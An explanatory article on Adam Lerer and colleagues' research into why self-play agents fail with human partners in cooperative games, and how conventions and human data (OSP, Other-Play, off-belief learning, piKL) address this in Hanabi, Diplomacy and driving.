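# Adam Lerer's case for human-compatible agents over pure self-play

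## Why does self-play win at chess but fail with human partners?

Self-play trains an agent by having it play a game with or against copies of itself. The agent tries moves, the rules determine the score, and training shifts the agent towards whatever scored well. This doesn't require any examples of human play. Programs trained this way play chess and Go far better than any person. Between 2018 and 2022, Adam Lerer, a research engineer at the AI laboratory of Facebook (later Meta), and various co-authors argued that this success does not carry over to games in which players need one another's cooperation. An agent that has only played with copies of itself can settle on habits that work perfectly among the copies but that no human shares, which makes it a poor partner for people, however strong it is.

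Lerer studied computer science and physics at MIT, according to a biography from the conference organiser RE•WORK, and then wrote software at D. E. Shaw Research for Anton, a supercomputer that simulates molecules. According to the speaker notes for Meetup's *Human-level Play in Diplomacy Through Language Models & Reasoning*, he was one of the original developers of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, at Facebook, where he also built agents for poker and the cooperative card game Hanabi. He later left Meta. *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2023) lists his affiliation as Google DeepMind, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to o1, its 2024 reasoning model.

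Lerer did his work on games with collaborators. Alexander Peysakhovich contributed equally to the first paper, according to the publication list on Lerer's homepage. His later co-authors included Hengyuan Hu, Jakob Foerster, Anton Bakhtin, David Wu and Noam Brown, who had earlier co-created two well-known poker programs. Lerer is the only person who co-wrote all the main papers, from the first to the one on Cicero, the 2022 agent that plays Diplomacy.

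### What an equilibrium guarantees

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each situation. A best response is a policy that scores highest when the other players' policies stay fixed. A set of policies is an equilibrium when each one is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing policy alone. Self-play repeatedly pushes each copy of the agent towards a best response to the other copies. If the policies stop changing, they have reached an equilibrium.

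Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Suppose that training has converged on an equilibrium, a pair of policies for White and Black in which neither player can gain by switching to another policy. If Black switches, Black's average result cannot improve, so White's cannot get worse. White can therefore count on at least the equilibrium result, on average, against every possible opponent, including a human champion who never appeared in training.

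It also doesn't matter which equilibrium training finds. If White plays its policy from one equilibrium and Black plays its policy from another, White secures at least the value of the first equilibrium, and Black holds White to at most the value of the second. The first value therefore cannot exceed the second, and swapping the two equilibria shows that the second cannot exceed the first. All equilibria thus have the same value and are equally safe, a result that goes back to John von Neumann in 1928. This guarantee assumes that training has fully converged, which no real run on a game as large as chess achieves. It also covers only safety, and a policy that is safe against everyone may not punish a weak opponent as hard as it could.

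If the two players share a single reward, equilibrium still means that the partner cannot gain by switching policy. But the partner's reward is now also the agent's, so a switch can only lower the agent's reward or leave it unchanged. The condition that protected White now implies that the agent does no better with a partner who has different habits than with a copy of itself, and may do far worse.

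Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) base their argument in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* on this difference. Following the philosopher David Lewis, they define a convention as one of several possible equilibria of a coordination game. They call two conventions incompatible if it is not an equilibrium for one player to follow the first while the rest follow the second. Their standard example is driving, where everyone keeping left is an equilibrium and so is everyone keeping right, but two drivers who follow different conventions on the same road would crash. A simulator that rewards arriving and penalises collisions gives both conventions the same score. More computing power would produce better drivers on whichever side training had settled on, but even unlimited computing power could not reveal which side the British use, because the simulator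 does not contain that information.

An agent has an even chance of matching its partner when there are two conventions, but a much smaller chance when they must share a language. In a task that Lerer and Peysakhovich took from earlier research, a speaker sees which of three coloured landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who must walk to the right one. A working language needs a different symbol for each landmark, so there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible languages, all equally good. If every language were equally likely to emerge, two separate training runs would agree completely in one pairing out of 6,840, and in roughly six out of seven they would not use the same symbol for any landmark. When Lerer and Peysakhovich paired speakers and listeners from separate runs, communication broke down and payoffs were low.

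The zero-sum guarantee holds only for two players. With three or more, one player's change of policy can hurt a second player while a third profits, so an equilibrium policy no longer protects the player using it. Yet Pluribus, which Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019, learned six-player poker through self-play without any human games and beat top professionals. A plausible reason is that poker offers little chance to cooperate, so there are few conventions for an agent to get wrong. The rules forbid collusion, and most hands soon come down to two or three players with opposed interests. Self-play can therefore succeed without the guarantee, but a good deal depends on how much the game rewards fitting in with the other players.

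Diplomacy, a seven-player board game about forming and breaking alliances, heavily rewards compatibility with human players. Meta AI described it as a game about people rather than pieces. In the abstract of his MIT CSAIL talk *Learning to Cooperate and Compete in Diplomacy*, Brown announced results "strongly suggesting" that self-play alone cannot reach superhuman strength there, in contrast to purely adversarial and purely cooperative games. Self-play's success in cooperative games is consistent with the driving example if the teams that succeed are made up of agents that trained together. Problems arise when a partner comes from outside the team. Brown made the general point again in October 2025, telling a Berkeley class that people's intuitions about self-play are overfit to games like Go and chess, according to the lecture notes *Multi-Agent AI* (2025).

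### Steering self-play with a few observations

If an agent does not know which convention people follow, a natural way to learn it is to watch them. Behavioural cloning, also called imitation learning, trains a model only to predict and copy the actions in recorded play. It usually needs many records, because a copied policy contains no information about the goal and becomes unreliable in situations the records do not cover.

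Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted their method to work with very few observations of the existing group. Each observation pairs a situation with the action a group member took in it. They assumed that the agent can also practise freely in a simulator and that the group is already playing some equilibrium. Ideally, one would list every equilibrium of the game and pick the one that makes the observed actions most probable. This is feasible in a toy game but not in a complex one, so they looked for a way to make ordinary training end up at the group's equilibrium.

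Their theorem explains, in a simplified setting, why a handful of observations can do this. Two players take turns replacing their policy with a best response to the other's current policy, and where they end up depends on their starting policies. The starting policies that lead to a given equilibrium form its basin of attraction. Suppose the learner begins with a random policy but overwrites it, in the observed situations only, with the actions that the group took. They prove that this never shrinks the basin of the group's convention, and that there is at least one situation whose observation enlarges it.

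The proof assumes Markov strategic complements, which means that when one player's policy moves closer to a convention, the other player's best response also moves closer, or at least no further away. One policy is closer than another if it follows the convention wherever the two differ. Overwriting a few actions moves the starting policy closer, and each round of best responses keeps it at least as close as it would have been without the change. A start that would have reached the convention anyway therefore still reaches it. The stronger half of the claim concerns a start that would have ended elsewhere. Suppose this policy is changed to follow the convention one situation at a time. The last change produces the convention itself, which lies in the basin, so one of the changes must have moved the policy into the basin. For a learner starting from the policy just before that change, observing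 that one situation is enough to reach the convention.

The data change only the starting point of training, because forcing a policy to match the observations throughout can create equilibria that the real game does not have. In the paper's example, five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that chose the same. The real equilibria are all-A and all-B. But if one agent must always play A, a new equilibrium appears in which the other four play B.

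Driving seems to satisfy the assumption of strategic complements, since every additional driver who keeps left makes keeping left more worthwhile. But the theorem also requires two players, deterministic policies and a learning process that always converges, and it does not cover neural networks, where there is no clean way to overwrite a policy in one situation and leave the rest alone. For those, Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed observationally augmented self-play (OSP), which has each simulated player maximise a sum:

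expected reward in the game + w × Σ log π(a | s)

The sum on the right runs over the observed pairs of situation s and action a for that player's role. π(a | s) is the probability that the player's policy gives to the observed action, and w sets how much imitation counts relative to reward. The first term is ordinary self-play and the second is behavioural cloning. Because all the simulated players train on an objective of this form, the agent's practice partners also move towards the group's convention, and the agent learns its part by playing with them. A constant w could in theory introduce false equilibria like the one with five agents. Letting w shrink to zero over time would rule them out, but the authors kept it at 1 and saw no sign of harm.

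### Traffic, language and a stag hunt

The traffic experiment put ten agents on a grid, each with a goal to reach and a view of only its immediate surroundings. Agents gained 1 point for reaching a goal, lost 0.1 for hitting a wall and lost 5 for hitting another agent. The researchers had to phase in the collision penalty gradually, because agents that faced the full penalty from the start learned never to move. Over 20 training runs, two conventions emerged, driving on the left and driving on the right. Agents did well among those they had trained with and worse when placed in a group with the other convention. OSP needed 20 observations, two for each of the ten agents, to guide a newcomer to the convention of nine agents it had not trained with. Behavioural cloning on the same 20 observations did not produce a competent driver.

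That number is less surprising than it sounds, because the simulator taught driving and the observations only had to settle a choice between two options. The language task has thousands of options, but three observations of a speaker, one for each landmark, would in principle reveal the whole vocabulary. Cloning was enough for the speaker, whose entire policy is a table from landmarks to symbols. It failed badly for the listener, which must also learn to move. With fewer than 1,024 observations, the cloned listener's payoffs were too low to appear on the paper's chart, while OSP produced listeners with high payoffs from relatively few observations. An agent needs both skill and a shared convention, and the comparison suggests that learning the convention from the group's data takes fewer observations than learning the skill.

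The competing conventions in those two games were equally good, but the third experiment used a Stag Hunt, where one is better than the other. Two agents move about an 8 × 8 grid that holds two plants and a stag. Stepping on a plant earns 1 point. If both agents step on the stag at the same time, each earns 5, but an agent that steps on it alone earns nothing. Early in training neither agent hunts reliably, so going after the stag rarely earns points, and both learn to gather plants. This happened in every ordinary training run. To get agents that hunted, Lerer and Peysakhovich had to train them in an altered game where plants were worth nothing and a lone hunter earned 0.1.

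With a moderate number of observations of these hunters, OSP often learned to hunt in the original game. When it did, it scored higher than two agents trained together from the start by ordinary self-play. This result is stronger than the one in traffic, where observations only helped a newcomer match a group. Here they led training to a better equilibrium than self-play found alone, so the case for learning from others does not rest only on arbitrary choices such as left or right.

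The experiments included no people. Every "existing group" consisted of agents the researchers had trained in small games, and the observations came from the full record of those agents' play. A real bystander seldom has such a record. In *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020) pointed out that recording the situation behind a driver's action might mean recording everything from the view in the mirror to the driver's mental workload. They added a second network that learns to distinguish the group's actions from the agent's, using actions recorded without their situations. With this network, the agent could learn a convention from as few as two complete observations.

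The assumption that the group already plays an equilibrium is harder to repair. It was almost guaranteed to hold when the group was a set of converged agents, but human players blunder and disagree about what is customary. Where OSP has no observations, it assumes that the partners are good at the game and consistent with one another. The less true this is, the more OSP trains with simulated partners who play differently from the real ones. Lerer and Peysakhovich left open whether such techniques would work with humans in more complex environments, and what to do when the players' interests partly conflict.

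## Can an agent learn to work with people without human data?

OSP needs at least a few observations of the group that the agent will join. In 2020 Lerer and Peysakhovich, now with Hengyuan Hu and Jakob Foerster, gave the agent no observations of its partner. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* called this problem zero-shot coordination. Two designers know the rules of a cooperative game. Each trains an agent alone, with no chance to agree on a strategy, and the two agents then play together. The paper's practical example was self-driving cars from different firms that meet in unfamiliar traffic. The firms can't settle in advance what every car will do in every situation, but they could all adopt the same training method, so the question is which method they should choose.

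Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs, so it can test a training method without human players. An agent that can't cooperate with others trained by the same method is unlikely to cooperate with people.

### The odd lever

Suppose two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1.0 and the tenth is worth 0.9. Nothing distinguishes the nine, so two players who both try for the full point must guess. They match one time in nine, for an expected score of about 0.11. The tenth lever is the only one both players can single out from the description of the game. If both pull it, they score 0.9 every time.

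Self-play never finds this answer. Two copies that train together settle on one of the nine better levers and earn 1.0, but a pair from another run will probably have settled on a different one. Other-Play changes what the agent maximises:

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

J is the expected score when the two players follow their parts of the policy, π₁ and π₂. Each φ is a symmetry of the game, a relabelling of situations and actions that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged, and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after a randomly chosen relabelling. In the lever game, the symmetries shuffle the nine equal levers and leave the tenth in place. If the policy is to pull lever three, the relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the average score is 1/9. No relabelling moves the tenth lever, so a policy of pulling it averages 0.9.

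Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too. They also proved that no other pair of methods scores higher among those that neither designer would gain by abandoning alone. The proof assumes that the players share no labels for the actions, but people often do. If the levers were numbered, two people might well both choose number one, and two drivers on a British road would both keep left. Other-Play treats such options as interchangeable even when people already have a convention for choosing between them.

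### Hanabi with shuffled colours

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. The team builds one stack for each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or uses a scarce hint token to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. The game ends after three wrongly played cards.

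Hints are scarce, so agents benefit from giving them extra meaning, and self-play produces private codes. One agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but a separately trained partner responded by playing its second card. The rules treat all colours alike, so the symmetries are the 120 ways of reordering them. During Other-Play training, each player sees the game with its own random reordering of the colours. A hint still points to the right cards, but a code that depends on a particular colour stops working.

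For each method, the researchers trained twelve agents that differed in network design and random seed. The base agent averaged 23.97 with its training partner and 2.52 in cross-play. Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. An auxiliary task designed specifically for Hanabi, in which the agent also learns to predict whether each of its cards is playable or safe to discard, raised it slightly more on its own, to 17.65. The two together raised it to 22.07, and scores with training partners stayed near 24 throughout.

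Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. In comparisons on the same deck, games with the Other-Play agent scored higher 15 times, tied twice and scored lower three times.

The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed, close to the Other-Play agent's score. With people, its score fell by more than half. Cross-play ranked the two agents correctly but badly underestimated the gap between them. Agents trained the same way can share habits that no person has, and pairing them with each other won't reveal this.

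### What shuffling cannot remove

Other-Play requires someone to supply the symmetries, which is easy for card colours but hard in general. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, avoided this by training a series of agents, each of which learns to play with the one before it. The Other-Play team had tried this idea in 2020 without success, but training all the agents at the same time made it competitive. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) learned 11 approximate symmetries of Hanabi instead of specifying them, and agents trained with these scored 23.59 with relabelled partners.

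A second weakness is that many arbitrary conventions don't depend on symmetry. One agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't change this convention, and a human partner has no way to guess it.

People also don't prepare for strangers in the way the theory assumes. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) points out that Hanabi players agree on conventions before a game and review them afterwards. In its experiment, 29 people played three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules based on common human conventions, without being told which was which. Scores did not differ significantly, but the players clearly preferred SmartBot and said they trusted and understood it more. Experienced players rated the Other-Play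 agent especially harshly. One participant scored 70 points in total with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot, but still expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a larger experiment with 241 people. A team's final score only weakly predicted how much people liked the agent, and self-play and cross-play scores were weak to moderate predictors. An agent can thus score well with people without following the conventions they rely on, and experts in particular seem to mind this.

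### Learning what a hint literally shows

Lerer also co-wrote *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), which presents a method that needs no list of symmetries. It starts from the difference between the literal content of a hint and what players infer from it. If a partner points out a green card, the card is certainly green, but whether the hint also means the card is safe to play depends on a convention.

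An off-belief agent interprets every past move as if a fixed policy had made it, and at first that policy is random. A random player's choice of hint reveals nothing about its intentions, so from a hint that a card is green, the agent learns only the card's color. When it plans ahead, however, it assumes that future moves will come from the competent policy it is currently learning, which makes hints worth giving. An agent trained as a best response to a random partner would gain nothing from giving hints, because that partner would not use the information.

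A given starting policy provably leads to only one solution, so separate training runs should in principle produce the same agent. In Hanabi, this agent scored 20.92 out of 25 when playing with itself, which suggests that players can earn most of the points without any conventions. Repeating the procedure, with each learned policy as the starting point for the next, adds inferences one level at a time. At the second level, for example, the agent assumes that its partner had a sensible reason for a hint.

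Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021, relies on a variety of training partners instead. It trains many separate self-play agents, saves copies of each at several stages, and trains a new agent as a best response to the whole collection. The early copies play badly, so the new agent also practises with unskilled partners. The method worked well with people in Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare meals in a shared kitchen.

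In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches in Hanabi. They built networks called human proxies to stand in for people. The proxies first learned to imitate the play in 101,096 two-player games from the website hanab.live, then improved through self-play with a penalty for drifting from the imitation policy. The researchers released only 1,858 two-player games for others to train on. The table gives average scores with the proxies.

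| Training method | Human games used | Score out of 25 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best response to cloned humans, full data | about 101,000 | 22.59 |
| Off-belief learning, fourth level | 0 | 21.04 |
| Best response to cloned humans, small data | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0 | 14.01 |
| Other-Play | 0 | 13.91 |
| Self-play with a penalty for leaving the cloned policy | 1,858 | 12.76 |
| Ordinary self-play | 0 | 10.16 |
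| Behavioural cloning | 1,858 | 2.12 |

Off-belief learning beat every method that used the small dataset and came within 1.55 points of the best result with the full one. That is strong evidence that an agent need not see human play before it can work with people, at least in this game. The agent with the best result had an advantage, because it practised with a clone built from the same data as the proxies. But the proxies model a single online community with its own written conventions, and the researchers had not yet tested them against real people. Lerer's group used human data again for its next Hanabi agent, in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022).

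An agent can also get human information from a written description instead of recorded games. The language model DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, averaged 5.43 with the two-player proxies when its prompt described only the state of the game. Adding an explanation of the community's conventions nearly doubled the average, to 9.91. Both scores are low, and each rests on only 100 games.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) provides more recent evidence with real people. In the study, 40 people played one-minute games of Overcooked with agents that had practised with a varied set of suboptimal artificial partners. Compared with agents trained using rival methods, these agents scored higher and collided with people less often per delivery, and people found them smoother to work with. Overcooked probably suits this approach better than Hanabi, because cooks mostly need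 to stay out of each other's way, whereas Hanabi players have to interpret signals.

### Driving without human drivers

Lerer and Peysakhovich used driving as an example of a convention that a simulator cannot reveal. But in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a driving policy at Apple without any recorded human driving. The policy practised with copies of itself for 1.6 billion kilometres in a simulator called Gigaflow. It beat specialised systems on three standard benchmarks. On one, built from recorded Waymo traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and its fault.

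The maps specified which side of the road to use, so the policy did not have to discover it. Each agent observes the direction of travel in nearby lanes. The reward favours driving in that direction and staying centred in the lane, and it penalises crossing a stop line at a red light. The designers also mirrored the maps at random, which turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, so the policy learned to follow the lanes on either side. Gigaflow mirrors the road for all drivers at once, whereas Other-Play would mirror it separately for each driver, which would prevent them from agreeing on a side.

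The result therefore doesn't contradict Lerer and Peysakhovich's claim, but it does weaken the practical case for collecting human data. Much of what drivers agree on is already in maps and traffic law, and designers can put it into a simulator directly. To handle the unwritten conventions, Gigaflow randomises the weights in each agent's reward, so some drivers are cautious, others run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. No agent can see another's weights. The designers wanted a defensive driver that stays safe without anyone's cooperation, and such a driver depends less on shared conventions.

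In 2024, Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky, who also co-wrote the Gigaflow paper, had trained drivers through self-play but penalised them for departing from a policy cloned from human driving. A follow-up, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), measured how much human data this requires. Agents gained one point for reaching the goal and lost one for colliding or leaving the road, with no reward for using the correct lane. In tests, each agent drove among road users that repeated recorded human movements. Agents trained by ordinary self-play collided in 2.1% of scenarios. Adding a penalty based on 30 minutes of human driving cut this to 0.7%, and 30 hours did no better. This fits the earlier finding with OSP that a few observations can be enough when agents learn the skill in simulation.

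The penalty improved how the agents drove more than how often they succeeded. Agents with the penalty kept larger gaps and yielded at intersections, and their collisions were much less severe. But they left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenarios instead of 0.6%, and the share of trips completed without an accident hardly changed, at about 97%. The comparison also used a much simpler reward than Gigaflow's, which has nine terms. So it shows that half an hour of recordings can partly replace careful reward design, but not that Gigaflow's drivers are incompatible with people. Both teams worked only in simulation, and a replayed driver cannot brake or swerve in response to the agent.

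Other attempts suggest that Gigaflow's design matters as much as its scale. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports training drivers for 100 billion steps and finding that more self-play alone did not prepare them for traffic that behaved differently from their training partners. It credits Gigaflow's varied rewards with solving this problem. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes agents built on Gigaflow's ideas for the Estonian city of Tartu, which fell short of Gigaflow's performance. They ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, as one would expect of agents trained only with copies of themselves.

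Researchers still disagree about whether to add human data to self-play. *SPACeR* (2025) ties self-play to a large model of human driving because agents that only maximise reward may behave unpredictably around people. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together without any demonstrations. *TerraZero* (2026) argues against imitation penalties on the grounds that they tie an agent to recorded behaviour when self-play could explore beyond it. In the experiments by Cornelisse and colleagues, however, the penalised agents drove substantially better than the cloned policies they were tied to, so the penalty did not limit them to the skill of those policies.

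## What went wrong with self-play in Diplomacy, and how did human data repair it?

Lerer's group tested the penalty in Diplomacy before Cornelisse and colleagues used it in driving. The group turned to it after pure self-play produced an agent that did far better among copies of itself than among unfamiliar players.

Each of Diplomacy's seven players commands the armies and fleets of a European power. The map has 75 locations, 34 of them supply centres, and a player wins by controlling 18 of these. Every turn, all players write an order for each of their units and reveal the orders simultaneously. A unit can hold, move, help carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. A lone unit can't dislodge a defender, so most attacks need support, and the support counts only if it matches the attack exactly. A French army in Piedmont can support a German army's move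 from Munich to Tyrolia, but if Germany sends that army to Bohemia instead, the French order has no effect. In no-press Diplomacy the players exchange no messages, so they must infer such plans from one another's moves.

The winner scores 100%. If nobody wins, players share the points in proportion to the square of their supply centre count, so three survivors with 16, 10 and 8 centres score 61%, 24% and 15%. Parity, the average score for each of seven equally good players, is 14.3%.

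### An agent that only its copies understand

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which Lerer co-wrote, describes DORA, an agent trained entirely through self-play. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, far too many to compare, so one neural network proposes plausible combinations and another estimates the value of the resulting positions. On each turn DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among the proposals for all players, plays its part of that equilibrium, and trains both networks on the result. During training it also tries local changes to good combinations and adds any that would do better against the current equilibrium.

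In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, self-play worked about as well as the zero-sum guarantee would suggest. DORA played 26 games against five leading players of the variant, including the one ranked first on webdiplomacy.net, and scored 87%, or 78% after the researchers corrected for luck in DORA's own random choices. An agent trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 86% of games even against DORA's strongest version, so DORA had not reached an exact equilibrium. But none of the five people had a winning record against it, even though they could practise against it as often as they liked.

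For the full game, the researchers compared DORA with SearchBot, which Jonathan Gray, Lerer, Bakhtin and Brown had built in 2020. SearchBot also computes an equilibrium on each turn, but it uses networks trained on human games to propose orders and evaluate positions. One DORA playing against six SearchBots scored 11.0%, somewhat below an equal share of 14.3%, while one SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored 1.1%.

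A lone SearchBot collapsed among six DORAs, which shouldn't have happened if DORA were merely the weaker player. Being outnumbered doesn't explain the collapse either, since SearchBot scored 49.4% among six copies of DipNet, an older agent that imitates people. The most telling comparison used two DORAs from separate training runs. One scored 7.5% among six copies of the other, and the other scored 3.2% with the roles reversed. A difference in strength can't explain why both did badly. A better explanation is that each run had settled on its own habits about whom to support and where to attack, and an outsider's orders didn't fit them. Bakhtin and colleagues called this the first strong evidence that Diplomacy has multiple equilibria.

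### Why a human starting point wears off

As a remedy, the same researchers started self-play from networks trained on human games. This helped a great deal at first, but further training made the agents less suited to opponents whose play came from human data. The best version, which kept drawing its candidate orders from the human-trained network throughout training, scored 36.3% among six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates but only 28.4% after 300,000. A version that was free to revise its candidate orders scored 18.6% after 300,000 updates.

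The starting point directly shapes only the early games. After that, each copy adapts to other copies that are also changing, and because they change together, their scores don't show that they are moving away from human play. The theory behind OSP, which says a good starting point could be enough, doesn't cover this case. Human Diplomacy players make mistakes that the copies can learn to punish, so the copies probably start moving away from human habits as soon as training begins.

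### A price for leaving human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, made human play part of the objective itself. Brown initiated the project, and Lerer helped formulate the method, called piKL, and evaluate it. It starts with a network trained by behavioural cloning, which serves as the anchor policy τ. When the agent searches for a move, it assumes that each player maximises

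expected reward − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the player's policy and λ is the anchor strength. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a))

The sum runs over the available actions a. The divergence is zero if the player chooses each action as often as the anchor does. It grows as the player favours actions that the anchor rarely chooses, and becomes infinite if the player ever chooses an action that the anchor never chooses.

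Suppose for a moment that the other players' policies are fixed, so that each action has a fixed expected reward Q(a). At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot help. This means that Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) must be the same for every action, which gives

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total turns the results into probabilities. Suppose action A is worth 1.0 and humans choose it 10% of the time, while action B is worth 0.8 and humans choose it 90% of the time. At λ = 1, the agent plays A about 12% of the time, slightly more often than humans do. At λ = 0.1 it plays A 45% of the time, and at λ = 0.01 it almost always plays A.

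At the middle setting, always playing A would earn 1.0 but incur a penalty of 0.23, for a net value of 0.77. Copying the human probabilities would earn 0.82 with no penalty. The 45% mixture does better than both, with a net value of 0.85. The agent therefore plays A more often than people do, but it doesn't abandon their usual choices, because the extra reward would be smaller than the added penalty.

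In a real game, the other players' policies aren't fixed, because every player responds to the others. The search therefore runs in rounds. In each round, every player picks an action from its current policy, updates its estimate of how well each action does against the others' choices, and updates its policy using a version of the formula. The anchor affects the policy in every round, whereas a human policy used only as a starting point loses its influence. Jacob and colleagues proved that, in the long run, the divergence between the resulting policy and the anchor cannot exceed the largest possible reward divided by λ.

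Lerer and his colleagues tested piKL on 226 human games that the cloned network had not seen, and in matches against six copies of that network. At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and also predicted human orders better. Some penalty for departing from human play therefore made the agent stronger, at least against imitations of people. DORA's preferred order matched the human one only 29.1% of the time.

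Results from chess and Go help explain why search can make a policy stronger without making it less human. In those games, an established search method that implicitly applies a similar penalty predicted human moves slightly better than cloning alone. For chess players rated around 1900, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. Strong players look ahead, and a network that doesn't search probably misses some of the moves they find. A cloned policy therefore models people imperfectly, partly because it plays worse than they do.

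### Diplodocus

Jacob and colleagues used piKL only to choose moves, with networks already trained on human games. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) also used it in self-play training, producing an agent called Diplodocus. Lerer was one of its main developers and worked mostly on a new version of piKL called DiL-piKL.

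DiL-piKL replaces the single λ with a range of values. In each round of the search, every player draws a λ at random, so the agent plans against some opponents who stick closely to typical human play and others who pursue reward more freely. When Diplodocus chooses its own orders, it uses a low λ of 0.0001, so it plays close to a best response to broadly human behaviour from the others. On the first turn it uses a higher value, which makes its openings more varied and more human-like.

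The anchor came from about 46,000 online games and stayed fixed throughout self-play. The researchers tracked its effect by measuring how well each agent's network predicted the moves in roughly 630 held-out human games. Agents without the penalty, including one that had started from human play, got worse at predicting these moves as training continued. Diplodocus-High, trained with larger values of λ, kept predicting human moves well while its score rose. Diplodocus-Low trained with a wider range of λ that included much smaller values.

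The natural rival to Diplodocus was BRBot, which learned an approximate best response to the cloned policy. The clone makes blunders that real players seldom make, and an agent that trains only against it can learn to rely on them. Diplodocus trains against a population that is still recognisably human but makes fewer of these blunders.

### The tournament

The researchers ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, all anonymous, and each of the four agents played 50 games. The population score in the last column comes from a separate test in which the agents played among various other bots.

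| Agent | Average score with people | Rank among 43 regular players | Score among bots |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 1 | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 3 | 29% |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4 | 6 | 18% |
| DORA | 13% ± 3 | 32 | 13% |

The ranks cover everyone who played at least five games and use Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of the opposition and the starting position. Both Diplodocus agents had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games. The closest human with a long record averaged 22% over 57 games.

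The margins are standard errors. Diplodocus-High led BRBot by 4 points, but the standard error of that difference is nearly 6 points, so the tournament can't establish that the penalty works better with people than a plain best response to cloned humans. It also can't establish, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged, that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The test among bots separates Diplodocus from BRBot much more clearly, but five of the eight bots used DiL-piKL, so they may have resembled the players Diplodocus had trained to face more than real people do.

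The gap of 13 or 14 points between Diplodocus and DORA is much harder to attribute to chance. Still, DORA's 13% meant that it did about as well with people as an average participant. Mismatched conventions did much less damage here than in Lerer and Peysakhovich's language task. A Diplomacy player can gain a good deal by using its own units carefully, even if it misreads its neighbours.

Three expert players also reviewed games by each agent without knowing which agent was which. All three chose one of the Diplodocus agents as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with, though they disagreed about which. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, and another called it very weak. All three considered DORA poor. One noted that it misjudged what humans were likely to do, as the convention argument predicts, but another saw easily avoidable blunders even when it was working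 alone. Some of DORA's trouble with people therefore probably came from playing badly in general, which the matches between separate DORAs could not reveal.

### Hanabi, and later uses of the penalty

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* uses the same kind of penalty at three stages to build a Hanabi agent called piKL3. The researchers first cloned human play from about 240,000 online games. They then used piKL with several values of λ to generate games by players of different strengths, and trained a model of people on those games. They trained the agent as a best response to this model, with a small penalty for departing from the cloned human play. Without that penalty, an agent may find odd moves that make a simulated partner play better but would confuse a real one. During play, the agent searches to avoid serious mistakes in unfamiliar situations, while staying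 close to its trained policy.

In the first experiment, 56 people of mixed skill each played one game with piKL3, one with a plain best response to cloned humans, and one with a human expert they didn't know. They averaged 17.18 out of 25 with piKL3, 16.73 with the best response, and 14.54 with the expert. The difference between the two agents was well within the margin of error. Expert participants did best with the human experts, scoring 23.14, compared with 19.29 with piKL3. The researchers attributed this to conventions that serious players share, and few such players were active on the site their training data came from.

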